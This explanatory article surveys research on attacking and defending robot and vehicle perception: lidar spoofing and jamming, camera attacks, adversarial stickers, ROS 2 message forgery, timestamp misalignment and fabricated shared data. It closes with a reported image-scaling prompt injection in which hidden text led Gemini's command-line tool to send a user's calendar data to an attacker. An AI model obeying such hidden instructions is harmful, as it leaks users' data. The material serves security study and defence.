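Suppose the patrol robot's lidar is measuring the distance to a crate 10 metres away. The real echo returns after about 67 nanoseconds. If the receiver instead registers a pulse from an attacker's laser at 167 nanoseconds, the lidar places the crate at 25 metres. At any true distance, a false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late adds about 15 metres, because light travels about 30 metres in that time and the formula halves this to account for the round trip.

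An ordinary lidar cannot reject the false pulse because it cannot distinguish a legitimate echo from any other light that arrives while its receiver is active (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026, *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*). The attacker's pulse also tends to be stronger than the genuine echo, since it comes straight from a laser and the echo is only the light that the crate scatters back.

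The same arithmetic limits where an attacker can place a false point. An attacker 20 metres from the robot who answers each pulse the moment it arrives creates a false point at 20 metres, and any delay moves the point further away. To fake an object at 5 metres, the attacker must send a pulse before the robot's own pulse reaches them, so they have to predict when the lidar will fire. Researchers call this a synchronised attack. Even then, the attacker can only move a point nearer or further along the line in which the lidar is pointing.

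An attacker can add an object by forging enough points, in a suitable shape, for the detector to report it. The detector is the software that finds objects in sensor data and draws boxes around them. To remove an object, the attacker moves its points elsewhere. One synchronised method moves them so close to the lidar that the sensor discards them as unreliable. Jamming floods the receiver with rapid pulses, which scatters the points at random distances and requires no prediction. Removal and jamming overlap, because a flood that covers only the directions in which a pedestrian appears will remove the pedestrian. Researchers use both names for the same attack.

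*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes how to interfere with a lidar using electromagnetic signals instead of lasers. The signals couple into the receiving circuit, the monitoring sensors and the beam-steering parts, even in lidars that have passed strict tests for electromagnetic compatibility.

### From sixty false points to a whole car

Early attacks on lidar could forge very few points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) aimed a laser at a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar and tried to make Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, report an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. The laser covered only about 8 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view, and simple patterns such as a fake wall produced no obstacle. They then searched for arrangements of points that would fool Apollo's detector. Standard optimisation succeeded 30% of the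 time, and adding a broader search raised that to about 75%. The attack required full knowledge of the detector. The researchers tested its effects on driving in Apollo's simulator, where it caused an emergency brake and kept a car from leaving a junction.

A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, yet 60 false ones were enough to make a detector report a car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Detectors learn to recognise cars that are partly hidden behind others and so produce few points, but they don't learn that a car with nothing in front of it should produce many more. Sun and colleagues copied the point patterns of partly hidden cars and placed them in the open, close to the vehicle under attack. This worked about 80% of the time against three different detector designs, without any knowledge of their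 internals.

They also used the explanation to build a defence. Their program, CARLO, looks for laser beams that have passed through space that a solid car would block, and it reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned detector reduced the rate to about 2.3%. The researchers got these results by adding forged points to recorded driving scans.

Better optics and electronics later ended the attacker's shortage of points. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used them to forge more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees on the same VLP-16, at distances of 2 to 10 metres. With that many points, an attacker can forge the shape of a whole car and need not exploit a weakness in the detector. The researchers therefore warn that defences may fail if they rely on forged cars looking different from real ones.

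Other lidars were much harder to control. The study covered nine models, and of the seven in its main comparison, the attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. The Velodyne VLP-32c fires two lasers at a time, so its false points come in pairs at the same distance. Four newer models randomise the timing of their pulses, and a fifth, the Hesai XT32, marks its pulses with what researchers call a fingerprint. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also prevent an attacker from synchronising with the lidar.

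When a lidar randomizes the timing of its pulses, an attacker's pulse meant to create a point at 5 metres creates it elsewhere. The typical error was 1.5 metres on a RoboSense Helios and up to 45 metres in either direction on a Livox Horizon. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues applied these errors to a forged car in recorded driving scenes. For five detectors trained on KITTI, a public driving dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 80–100% to averages of 16–34%.

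The detector's training data mattered just as much. One detector design still reported the forged car every time when trained on the public dataset nuScenes, and 10% of the time when trained on Apollo's own data. The nuScenes version would report a car from as few as ten scattered points. The test favored the attacker by counting any detected box that overlapped the forged car at all as a success. Even so, a buyer of a lidar with random timing can't assume that it prevents phantom cars without also testing the detector.

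Random timing does little against flooding, because a fast enough stream of pulses hits every measurement no matter when the lidar fires. In an outdoor test, flooding hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. The XT32 lidar's fingerprint worked better. The XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the gap between them and accepts only a pair with the expected gap. Flooding altered only 113 of its points, about 2%.

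Changing a hundred points is much more effective for adding a car than for removing one, because a sensitive detector may report a car from a hundred forged points, while deleting a hundred points from a real car leaves most of its points. In the modelled tests, a fingerprint as strong as the XT32's reduced the success of removal attacks by 63% on average and of addition attacks by only 3%.

In the study, the flood affected only 28 points on an Ouster OS1-32 because the researchers had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength. An attacker with a matching laser might affect many more.

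### A pedestrian hidden at 60 kilometres per hour

Until 2025, published attacks on moving targets had worked only at speeds up to about 5 kilometres per hour and distances up to about 15 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran their experiment on a private test road. A working lidar constantly emits infrared light, so their equipment could find it with an infrared camera and keep a laser pointed at it from 110 metres away. The attack hardware cost about $2,300, not counting laboratory instruments.

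The laser stood 2 metres from the lane, and a pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the laser. A car with a lidar on its roof drove towards them four times at each of six speeds. The researchers tested a Livox Horizon, which has random timing, and a Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprints. Against the AT128 they used a new version of the flood, which concentrates the attack pulses in the moments when the lidar is scanning the pedestrian. Putting the pulses closer together raises the chance that some pair of them has the right gap. In bench tests, this version removed all the targeted points on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32.

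The table gives the results at 60 kilometres per hour. It also shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian when nobody was attacking.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
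| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Horizon experiment, the system always detected the pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres without an attack, but almost never did during one. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues give the braking distance at this speed as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. A car that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres and takes half a second to react travels 8 metres before it starts to brake, so it can't stop in time.

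The AT128 result is convincing only at longer range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% success rate there is no evidence that the attack had any effect. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never did with it. A separate test on the fingerprinted XT32 gives clearer evidence at short range, with the attack hiding a car 12 metres away with 98% success over 15 seconds.

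The study tested perception on a car moving at 60 kilometres per hour, but software did not drive that car. It tested driving decisions at low speed, on a small autonomous vehicle with a Velodyne VLP-32c lidar and the open-source Autoware driving software. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at up to 5 kilometres per hour. In another run, at up to 15 kilometres per hour, a forged wall made the vehicle stop and stay stopped for as long as the attack lasted. A crash at high speed is an inference from these results, though a reasonable one for a vehicle that detects obstacles by lidar alone. Commercial robotaxis also use cameras and radar and may have unpublished defences.

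### A false wall that shifts the robot's position

Many robots also use lidar to work out where they are. The software compares each scan with earlier ones and finds the movement that best lines them up, a method called scan matching. If every wall appears one metre closer, the software estimates that the robot has moved forward by a metre. An attacker who can move enough of the points in a scan can therefore shift the robot's estimate of its position, much as forged satellite-navigation signals would.

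*SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated such an attack on a moving robot, guided by a score for how vulnerable scan matching is at each place. The attack worked best where there were few features to match. In a street or a furnished room, the real walls and corners outweighed a stationary false wall.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, made the false wall move back and forth, and shaped it so that its errors all pushed the estimate in the same direction. The wall must not move too far between scans, because the software discards matches that are too far apart. In simulation, they placed the laser at 100 points along each of three courses and tested three localisation programs. They counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres, which is a high threshold, since an error of 0.29 metres may be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. Attacks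 with the moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall.

They also tested the attack indoors on a real VLP-16 with a motion sensor attached and reported a success rate of nearly 100%. But the 100 trials were repeated runs of the software with different random starting values for each recorded dataset, not 100 separate physical attacks. The attacker also had to know the lidar's firing pattern, so random timing or pulse fingerprints may well prevent the attack.

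The patrol robot would be an easy target if it carried an older lidar, because it follows a known route every night. A robot whose position estimate is off by 3 metres could unlock the wrong door while its obstacle detector works normally.

Nagata and colleagues' defence compares the lidar's estimate of movement with that of inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and are unaffected by lasers. If the two disagree too much, the robot ignores the lidar and navigates by the inertial sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were genuine and the detector caught 97% of the errors that the attacks caused. Inertial estimates drift over time, so the defence works better against short attacks than long ones. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is hard to tune for a route the designer does not know in advance.

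### Lidar defences and the attacks they faced

Flooding remains the hardest attack to stop, and two defences from 2026 address it. Nonaka and colleagues built a lidar chip that randomises the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. If the chip sends a pair with strengths in the ratio 5 to 3, a crate weakens both pulses by the same factor, so the echo keeps that ratio. A pair of attack pulses that matches the gap by chance will usually not match the ratio.

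In their test, a flood erased a pedestrian 40 metres away. None of the measurements succeeded without the new check, and 73% succeeded with it. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, rather than running it on the chip. They tested only the basic flood, not the concentrated version that defeats gap fingerprints. An attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would preserve both the gap and the ratio, and Nonaka and colleagues say that stopping this would require another defence.

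The other defence is meant to recover the scene after the flood has reached the receiver. A lidar records how the returning light rises and falls over time, picks out the highest peak and normally discards the rest. During a flood the highest peak comes from the attacker, but the genuine echo often remains as a smaller peak. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, trained a neural network to find that smaller peak. They used the fact that many lidars receive light from several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so every receiver picks up the same attack pulses, while genuine echoes arrive at different times from different surfaces.

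Yoshida and colleagues trained the network only on simulated attacks and tested it on a real lidar that they had modified with a supplier. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 kilometres per hour. The physical tests used only the basic flood, and a steady beam strong enough to saturate the receiver might leave no smaller peak for the network to find. The method also needs data that most lidars throw away, so an owner could not add it to an existing robot with a software update alone.

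| Defence | Attack in the test | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for blocked beams (Sun and colleagues) | Forged car with few points | Recorded scans with forged points | Success fell from about 80% to 5.5% |
| Random timing | Forged car | Recorded scans with measured timing errors | Success fell to 16–34% on average for KITTI-trained detectors |
| Random timing | Basic flood | Road, 60 km/h | Pedestrian hidden at least 96% of the time beyond 20 m |
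| Gap fingerprint | Basic flood | Bench | About 2% of points altered on the XT32 |
| Gap fingerprint | Concentrated flood | Bench | 96% of targeted points removed on the XT32 |
| Gap and strength fingerprint (Nonaka and colleagues) | Basic flood | Indoors, check applied afterwards | 73% of measurements protected |
| Waveform reconstruction (Yoshida and colleagues) | Basic flood | Stationary and driving | 92% and 73% of hidden vehicles recovered |
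| Inertial comparison (Nagata and colleagues) | Moving false wall | Simulation | 97% of attack-induced errors detected |

Most of the lidar evidence since 2023, on both attacks and defences, comes from one laboratory at Keio University in Japan and its partners. The group publishes unusually detailed measurements and has repeatedly broken its own favoured defences. But an independent team with different equipment might get quite different percentages, particularly for the newest defences.

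### Light, sound and radio against cameras

A bright light can saturate a camera's photodiodes, so that the affected pixels read white whatever is in front of them. An attacker can't change a distance by delaying a pulse, because a camera does not time echoes. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015), in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, blinded a vehicle camera in the laboratory with commodity hardware. Blinding is mainly an attack on availability, since it removes the robot's picture without supplying a convincing false one. The robot can recognise an all-white image and stop, but an intruder may want it to stop.

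Sound can disturb a camera through its image stabiliser, which measures shaking with inertial sensors and shifts the lens or picture to compensate. Certain sounds make the mechanical parts of those sensors vibrate, so the stabiliser corrects for a movement that never happened and blurs the picture. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can choose the blur so that a detector misses an object, mislabels it or reports one that isn't there. They tested the attack on four academic detectors and on Apollo's. Cameras without a stabiliser are immune to it.

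Radio interference has a much shorter demonstrated range. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the data in an image sensor's cable with an antenna at most 20 centimetres away, whereas the laser in the lidar road test worked from 110 metres.

An attacker can also fool a camera and a lidar at the same time without sending a signal to either. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, used a computer to design ordinary-looking objects, such as traffic cones, whose shape alters both the lidar's points and the camera's pixels so that detectors miss them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against software that fuses data from the two sensors, and the researchers confirmed the effect on real sensors with a 3D-printed object. In simulation, a vehicle running an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time. For the patrol robot, one such object on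 the floor could cause two of the sensor failures that its designer allowed for.

### Thirty tests on four cars

Printed adversarial patches need no equipment at the scene once the attacker has attached them. Researchers have mostly tested them on downloadable detectors, but *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested them on four commercially available cars.

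Wang and colleagues tested four cars from a list of five 2023 and 2024 models by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. They don't reveal which four, and call them C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which gives five pairings of car and sign. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers. For each method, they designed stickers on two openly available detectors, hoping that a sticker that fools one detector would also fool another. Five pairings, three methods and two detectors make 30 combinations, and they ran each three times.

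The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove towards it at 5 miles per hour. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the driver the sign when they needed it. Without stickers, every car showed every sign.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from C2, using different methods. The other 28 failed in every run, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar detectors. The method with the best published figure, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, although its original paper reported success against a commercial vehicle.

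Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination, since an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The 84 failures together are much better evidence that these stickers rarely transfer to commercial cars. They don't show that the cars are secure, because an attacker who owned a C2 could try several stickers and keep one that worked. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every sale by all five brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumed that each brand's models behave alike.

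### When a car remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it should have disappeared from view. To investigate, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. These cars cleared the sign only as they passed the spot or, if it was a speed limit, displayed it only then. C1 never kept the sign in memory.

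This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. If the car sees a real sign clearly at any moment during its approach, it remembers it, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's chances of success at m successive moments, Wang and colleagues' formulas amount to

hiding succeeds = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

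faking succeeds = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of 20 detection moments. The chance of hiding it throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so even a 10% chance at each of the 20 moments gives the attacker an 88% chance of making the car remember a sign that does not exist.

Twenty moments is realistic for the car-park test, because a car at 5 miles per hour takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and one second was enough for the cars to memorise a sign. At 30 miles per hour the same approach takes less than four seconds. With four moments instead of 20, the chance of hiding the sign throughout rises to 66%. The researchers chose the slow speed for safety, but it may have made the stickers look less effective than they would be on a road.

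This correction changes the published success rates considerably. Wang and colleagues reprinted the stickers and tested them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres, against the detectors they were designed to fool. One method hid the stop sign in 56.8% of cases on average, but the formula gives it only a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Another method's success rate at hiding the sign fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. That method's fake signs, by contrast, had an 87.6% chance of fooling a car that remembers signs.

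Memory does not explain the results on the four cars. All six attacks on C1's stop-sign recognition failed even though C1 has no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, does have it. Wang and colleagues suggest only that memory may be one major factor. The simplest explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the stickers never fooled the cars' detectors.

The formulas also assume that the moments are independent, which is doubtful. The same camera views the same sticker in the same light, so an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. Suppose a car makes ten approaches of 20 moments each, and the attack fails at 20 of the 200 moments. If all 20 failures fall in one approach, the attack hides the sign throughout the other nine, and its success rate is 90%. If two fall in each approach, the car detects the sign at some point in every approach,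 and the success rate is zero. The 12% calculated by assuming independence is one possible value between these extremes.

The successes against C2 suggest that the moments are related. If each moment had an independent 90% chance, the attack would hide the sign for three whole approaches in a row only about once in 550 attempts, yet two different stickers did so. Either their success rate at each moment was close to 100%, or their successes tended to occur together. Whether or not the moments are independent, the chance of hiding a sign throughout an approach can't exceed the chance at the worst moment. A sticker that works only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres will fail on at least nine approaches in ten against a car with memory, however well it works from further away.

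## Experiments that alter data between sensor and model

An attacker can mislead an agent whose camera or lidar works perfectly by changing the data after the sensor captures it. This requires access to the machine, its network or another device that shares data with it, but not a laser or line of sight. Researchers have attacked several points along the data pipeline, and the access they assume varies considerably.

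### A false photograph from inside the robot

The earliest of these points is the program that hands sensor data to the middleware. In an experiment from *Seeing is Not Believing*, malicious code ran alongside a robot arm's software and changed messages just before ROS 2 signed and encrypted them. The attacker needed to run code on the robot's computer as an ordinary user, but did not need administrator rights, stolen keys or physical access. An attacker could gain this access if the robot's owner installed a doctored software package.

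The arm's task was to pick up an object and put it in a set place. The attacker steered the real arm from a keyboard while a simulated copy did the task correctly, and the malicious code reported the copy's joint positions instead of the real ones. The researchers ran the task 100 times with ROS 2 security on and 100 times with it off. In all 200 runs, the arm did something unauthorised while the operator's display showed normal work. The researchers also tried four statistical checks on the forged joint readings. The best one, which had learned how genuine readings vary over time, caught only 13% of the attacks.

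The attack on the camera was more limited. The code intercepted the final photograph of the workspace and replaced it with one that a VLM had generated from a real picture of the starting scene and the simulator's view of the finished task. The false photograph shows the object where it should be. The researchers present the pictures for comparison, but their success rates concern joint readings, so it is unclear how often such a photograph would fool a person or another robot.

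The researchers replaced a single photograph because they consider it impractical to forge several live video feeds at once. That is reasonable for generated video, but an attacker could loop recorded video instead. The warehouse's fixed camera covers the same bay every night, so a loop only has to match the current lighting and any objects that may have moved. For example, it must not show a parked lorry that has since left. The patrol robot's camera is a harder target because each recorded frame would have to match the robot's position and heading.

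### Forged messages in ROS

Programs in ROS exchange data through named channels called topics. A camera driver publishes frames to a topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them. In an unsecured system, any other program on the network can publish to the same topic, so an attacker needs only access to the robot's network. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* that messages do not name their publisher, so the receiving program has little basis for choosing between two sources that disagree.

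*RIPA* (2026) sent false lidar messages to simulated ROS 2 robots controlled by a large language model, and followed the effects through to the robots' movements. The lidar attack depended on ROS 2's default settings. It fails once the owner turns on authentication, because an unauthorised program cannot then publish to the lidar topic.

When security is on, each program or group of programs holds a certificate signed by an authority that the robot's owner controls, and a signed permission file listing the topics it may publish or read. On the patrol robot, the camera driver would have permission to publish frames, but a battery monitor would not.

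According to the official ROS documentation, security is off by default, even when the necessary files are present. After the owner turns it on, a misconfigured program will still start without protection unless the owner also selects a strict mode. An owner can therefore believe the robot is secure when part of it is not. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that surveys of ROS 2 systems have found many in this half-configured state.

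Deng and colleagues looked for flaws that remain when the configuration is correct. They built a formal model of how ROS 2 programs communicate and used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for any that break a stated rule. It led them to four flaws, two of which let an attacker publish false data:

- When an owner withdraws a permission, ROS 2 replaces the old permission file but does not cancel it. A malicious robot can keep a copy, which still carries a valid signature, and go on using it.
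- New permissions take effect only when a program restarts its connection to the topic, so a malicious robot can keep its old permissions by never restarting.

The other two flaws only reveal information. The attacker in this study has more access than the attacker in *RIPA* because they fully control one robot that legitimately belongs to the group.

In a simulated delivery campus, one robot kept its right to publish on a second robot's position topic. It sent false positions more often than the second robot sent true ones, so the control station planned a route from the wrong starting point. The second robot followed that route from its actual position and crashed into obstacles. Deng and colleagues observed similar crashes with three small physical robots running an Amazon warehouse program. The ROS 2 developers responded with instructions for cancelling old certificates by hand, but had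 no automatic fix at the time of the study. The model checker finds real flaws but can miss others, so there may be more than the four it found.

The Data Distribution Service (DDS), the communication standard underneath ROS 2, also has a weakness. In *Data Distribution and Redistribution*, Lauser, Müller and colleagues (2025) used an automated prover to examine its security rules. They proved that the handshake, in which two programs establish each other's identity and agree on a secret, is sound. They also proved that the encryption keeps messages secret and prevents outsiders from forging new ones. But the prover failed to show that the encryption stops replays, because the receiver never checks whether it has already decrypted the same message.

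Messages also carry sequence numbers, and a receiver discards any message whose number it has already seen. But in some configurations, the standard encrypts a message's contents and leaves its sequence number unprotected. An attacker on the network can then record an encrypted message, raise the number and send it again without knowing any key. Lauser and colleagues did this with an open-source version of DDS, using short text messages rather than sensor data. Signing the whole message, including the number, prevents this replay. Deng and colleagues found that ROS 2 security signs whole messages by default in the DDS version they tested, which should block it. An owner who relaxes that default, perhaps to save computing time on large camera frames, could expose the robot again.

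### Timestamps that make old data look new

The next step in the pipeline matches readings from different sensors. A camera might take 30 frames a second while a lidar makes ten scans, so the fusion program has to decide which frame belongs with which scan. It generally does so by comparing timestamps. If the camera's frame has timestamp t_C and the lidar's scan has timestamp t_L, the program pairs each frame with the scan closest in time, provided that

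|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance, for example 0.1 seconds. The program does not look at the contents of the frame or the scan.

Suppose the camera takes a frame at 10.0 seconds and the lidar makes a scan at 10.5 seconds. With correct timestamps, the program would not pair them. If an attacker changes the frame's timestamp to 10.5, the difference becomes zero and the program pairs the old frame with the new scan. The frame's contents are unaltered, as in a replayed video.

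A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second, so a frame that is half a second old shows a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead as if it were 50 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 33 metres to stop. If it starts braking when the frame shows the lorry 35 metres away, the lorry is really 25 metres away, and the vehicle hits it at about 10 metres per second. Software could subtract the 10 metres if it had the frame's true age, but the false timestamp hides that age.

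*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack DejaVu and considers three kinds of access to a vehicle's internal network. An attacker with a device on the network can interfere with the computers' shared clock, because the usual protocol for setting it has no built-in authentication. An attacker who controls a sensor's computer can write false timestamps directly. If ROS 2 security is off, an attacker can run a program that records genuine sensor messages and republishes them later with new timestamps.

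Researchers tested the clock attack on a bench network of four small computers. Two replayed recorded camera and lidar data, a third paired the camera data with the lidar data, and the fourth belonged to the attacker. The attacker's computer advertised itself as the best available clock, became the time source for the others, and repeatedly set their time back. The camera and lidar computers recovered at different moments, and the matching program began to accept pairs that looked simultaneous but came from different times.

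To measure the effect on perception, the researchers delayed recorded data by one to five frames and ran three fusion models on it. Two of them, MVXNet and BEVFusion, detect objects in three dimensions. The table gives their mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more real objects and lower when it makes more false detections.

| Model and dataset | Object | No delay | Lidar one frame late |
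|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | Car | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, KITTI | Pedestrian | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, KITTI | Cyclist | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Car | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Pedestrian | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Motorcycle | 75.9 | 46.6 |

MVXNet's score for cars fell by 88.5% when the lidar was one frame late, about a tenth of a second on KITTI. A late camera made almost no difference to MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4%. Both models evidently take an object's position mainly from the lidar. When both sensors were one frame late, BEVFusion's score for cars dropped to 9.6.

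These falls in mAP could occur even if the models still detected most of the cars, because a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box closely enough. The usual KITTI rule for cars requires an overlap (IoU) of at least 70%. If a car 4 metres long moves 1 metre between scans, the old box and the new one share 3 metres out of a combined 5, or 60%. That counts as a failure, although a driving program might tolerate a 1-metre error in a car's position. With a delay of five frames, Shahriar and colleagues found that many boxes shifted towards where the objects had been, and some objects were no longer detected.

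The third model, MMF-JDT, tracks cars from frame to frame and depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced its tracking accuracy by 73%, on a measure that counts missed cars, false detections and cases where one car is tracked as another. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced accuracy by only 1.4%, whereas random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5%. The 1.4% drop is less reassuring than it looks because five frames of KITTI data last about half a second, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time. The tracker was following cars consistently, but in old data.

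Shahriar and colleagues then tested the consequences for driving by running Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo. Their program published old lidar scans with new timestamps just before the genuine scans were due. In one run the vehicle failed to register an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and it hit a kerb. The simulated vehicle had three lidars and used its only camera for traffic lights, so these crashes show the danger of stale lidar data more than that of mismatched cameras and lidars.

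The researchers also built a detector that converts each camera frame and lidar scan into a comparable form and measures their similarity across three consecutive messages. It raises an alarm if the pattern differs from what it learned on attack-free data. They report its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates an attacked sample as more suspicious than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

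| Dataset | Constant delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| nuScenes | 0.985 | 0.881 |

Random delays are harder to detect because the frames and scans sometimes happen to match. Even the best of these scores may not be good enough for a car, because at ten pairs a second, a detector with a false-alarm rate of only 1% would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The researchers also trained and tested the detector on the same datasets, and they expect it to do worse in unfamiliar surroundings or against an attacker who adapts to it. If an attacker delayed both sensors equally, the frames and scans would still match, and the vehicle would have to compare them with something else, such as its wheel sensors, to notice the delay.

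Shahriar and colleagues did not test DejaVu on a physical vehicle, where ordinary network delays would make precise timing harder for the attacker. The attacker must also learn which sensors the vehicle has and how its network connects them.

### False reports from other vehicles

In collaborative perception, a vehicle's fusion program also receives data from other vehicles, which share what their sensors detect so that each can learn about objects it cannot see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. These reports are most useful when they cover places the receiver cannot see, but the receiver then has no way to check them. Signing the reports does not solve this problem, because the attacker may own a car that takes part in the system.

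Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, showed that a malicious participant could fabricate data fast enough to make other vehicles brake hard or raise their risk of collision as they drove. As a defence, they proposed that honest vehicles jointly check the shared data. If one vehicle reports a car where two others see empty space, the conflict exposes the false report. In simulation, this cross-check detected 91.5% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 3%.

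The cross-check is less useful when attacks are rare. If one report in a thousand is false, it will on average flag about one false report and 30 genuine ones per thousand, so about 97% of its alarms will be mistaken. It also needs enough other vehicles that can see the place in question. If there are none, the receiver has nothing to compare the report with. If there is only one, the receiver can tell that the two vehicles disagree but not which is wrong, just as the patrol robot could not choose between two pairs of sensors.

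*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a later attack that avoids obvious conflicts. It leaves real objects in the shared data but changes their positions and orientations by amounts too small for existing detectors to flag. For example, if a car is parked half a metre outside the receiver's lane and a false report moves it 0.8 metres toward the lane, the car appears to stick out 0.3 metres into the lane, and the receiver may brake. A cross-check has to tolerate some disagreement because uncompromised sensors also make errors, and the attacker keeps the changes within that tolerance.

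On one simulated dataset and one recorded on real roads, the attacks caused detection errors in more than 90% of attempts and largely evaded current defences. The errors led to dangerous behaviour, such as unnecessary hard braking, in at most half of the scenarios. This gap is a good reason to distrust attack success rates that count only perception errors, because many of those errors involve objects that don't affect the vehicle's path.

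### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described how an attacker can exploit the resizing step by preparing an image that shows a person one thing at full size and shows the model something else after shrinking. The attacker starts with an innocent image S and a target T, which is what the model should receive, and looks for the smallest change Δ for which

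scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

This is possible because many shrinking methods do not use all the pixels equally, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. When software reduces an image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, the simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 8 by 8 and ignores the other 63. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, less than 2% of the image, controls everything the model receives. At full size, the changes look like faint specks or go unnoticed. More elaborate methods blend several pixels but still give some of them much more weight. Averaging the whole block makes the attack much harder to hide, because the attacker must then change most of the image.

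For years, image-scaling attacks were mainly a way to make image classifiers choose the wrong label. If the model can read text, an attacker can instead hide an instruction that appears when the image is shrunk. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI agent product. In the most serious case, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the hidden text led the tool to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

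That theft also required the user to have connected the tool to Zapier, a service that carries out actions in other applications, with a default configuration that approved every action without asking. The attackers had to submit test patterns to work out which shrinking method each product used. Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack but did not report success rates, so its results show that these products were vulnerable in 2025 but not how reliably the attack worked.

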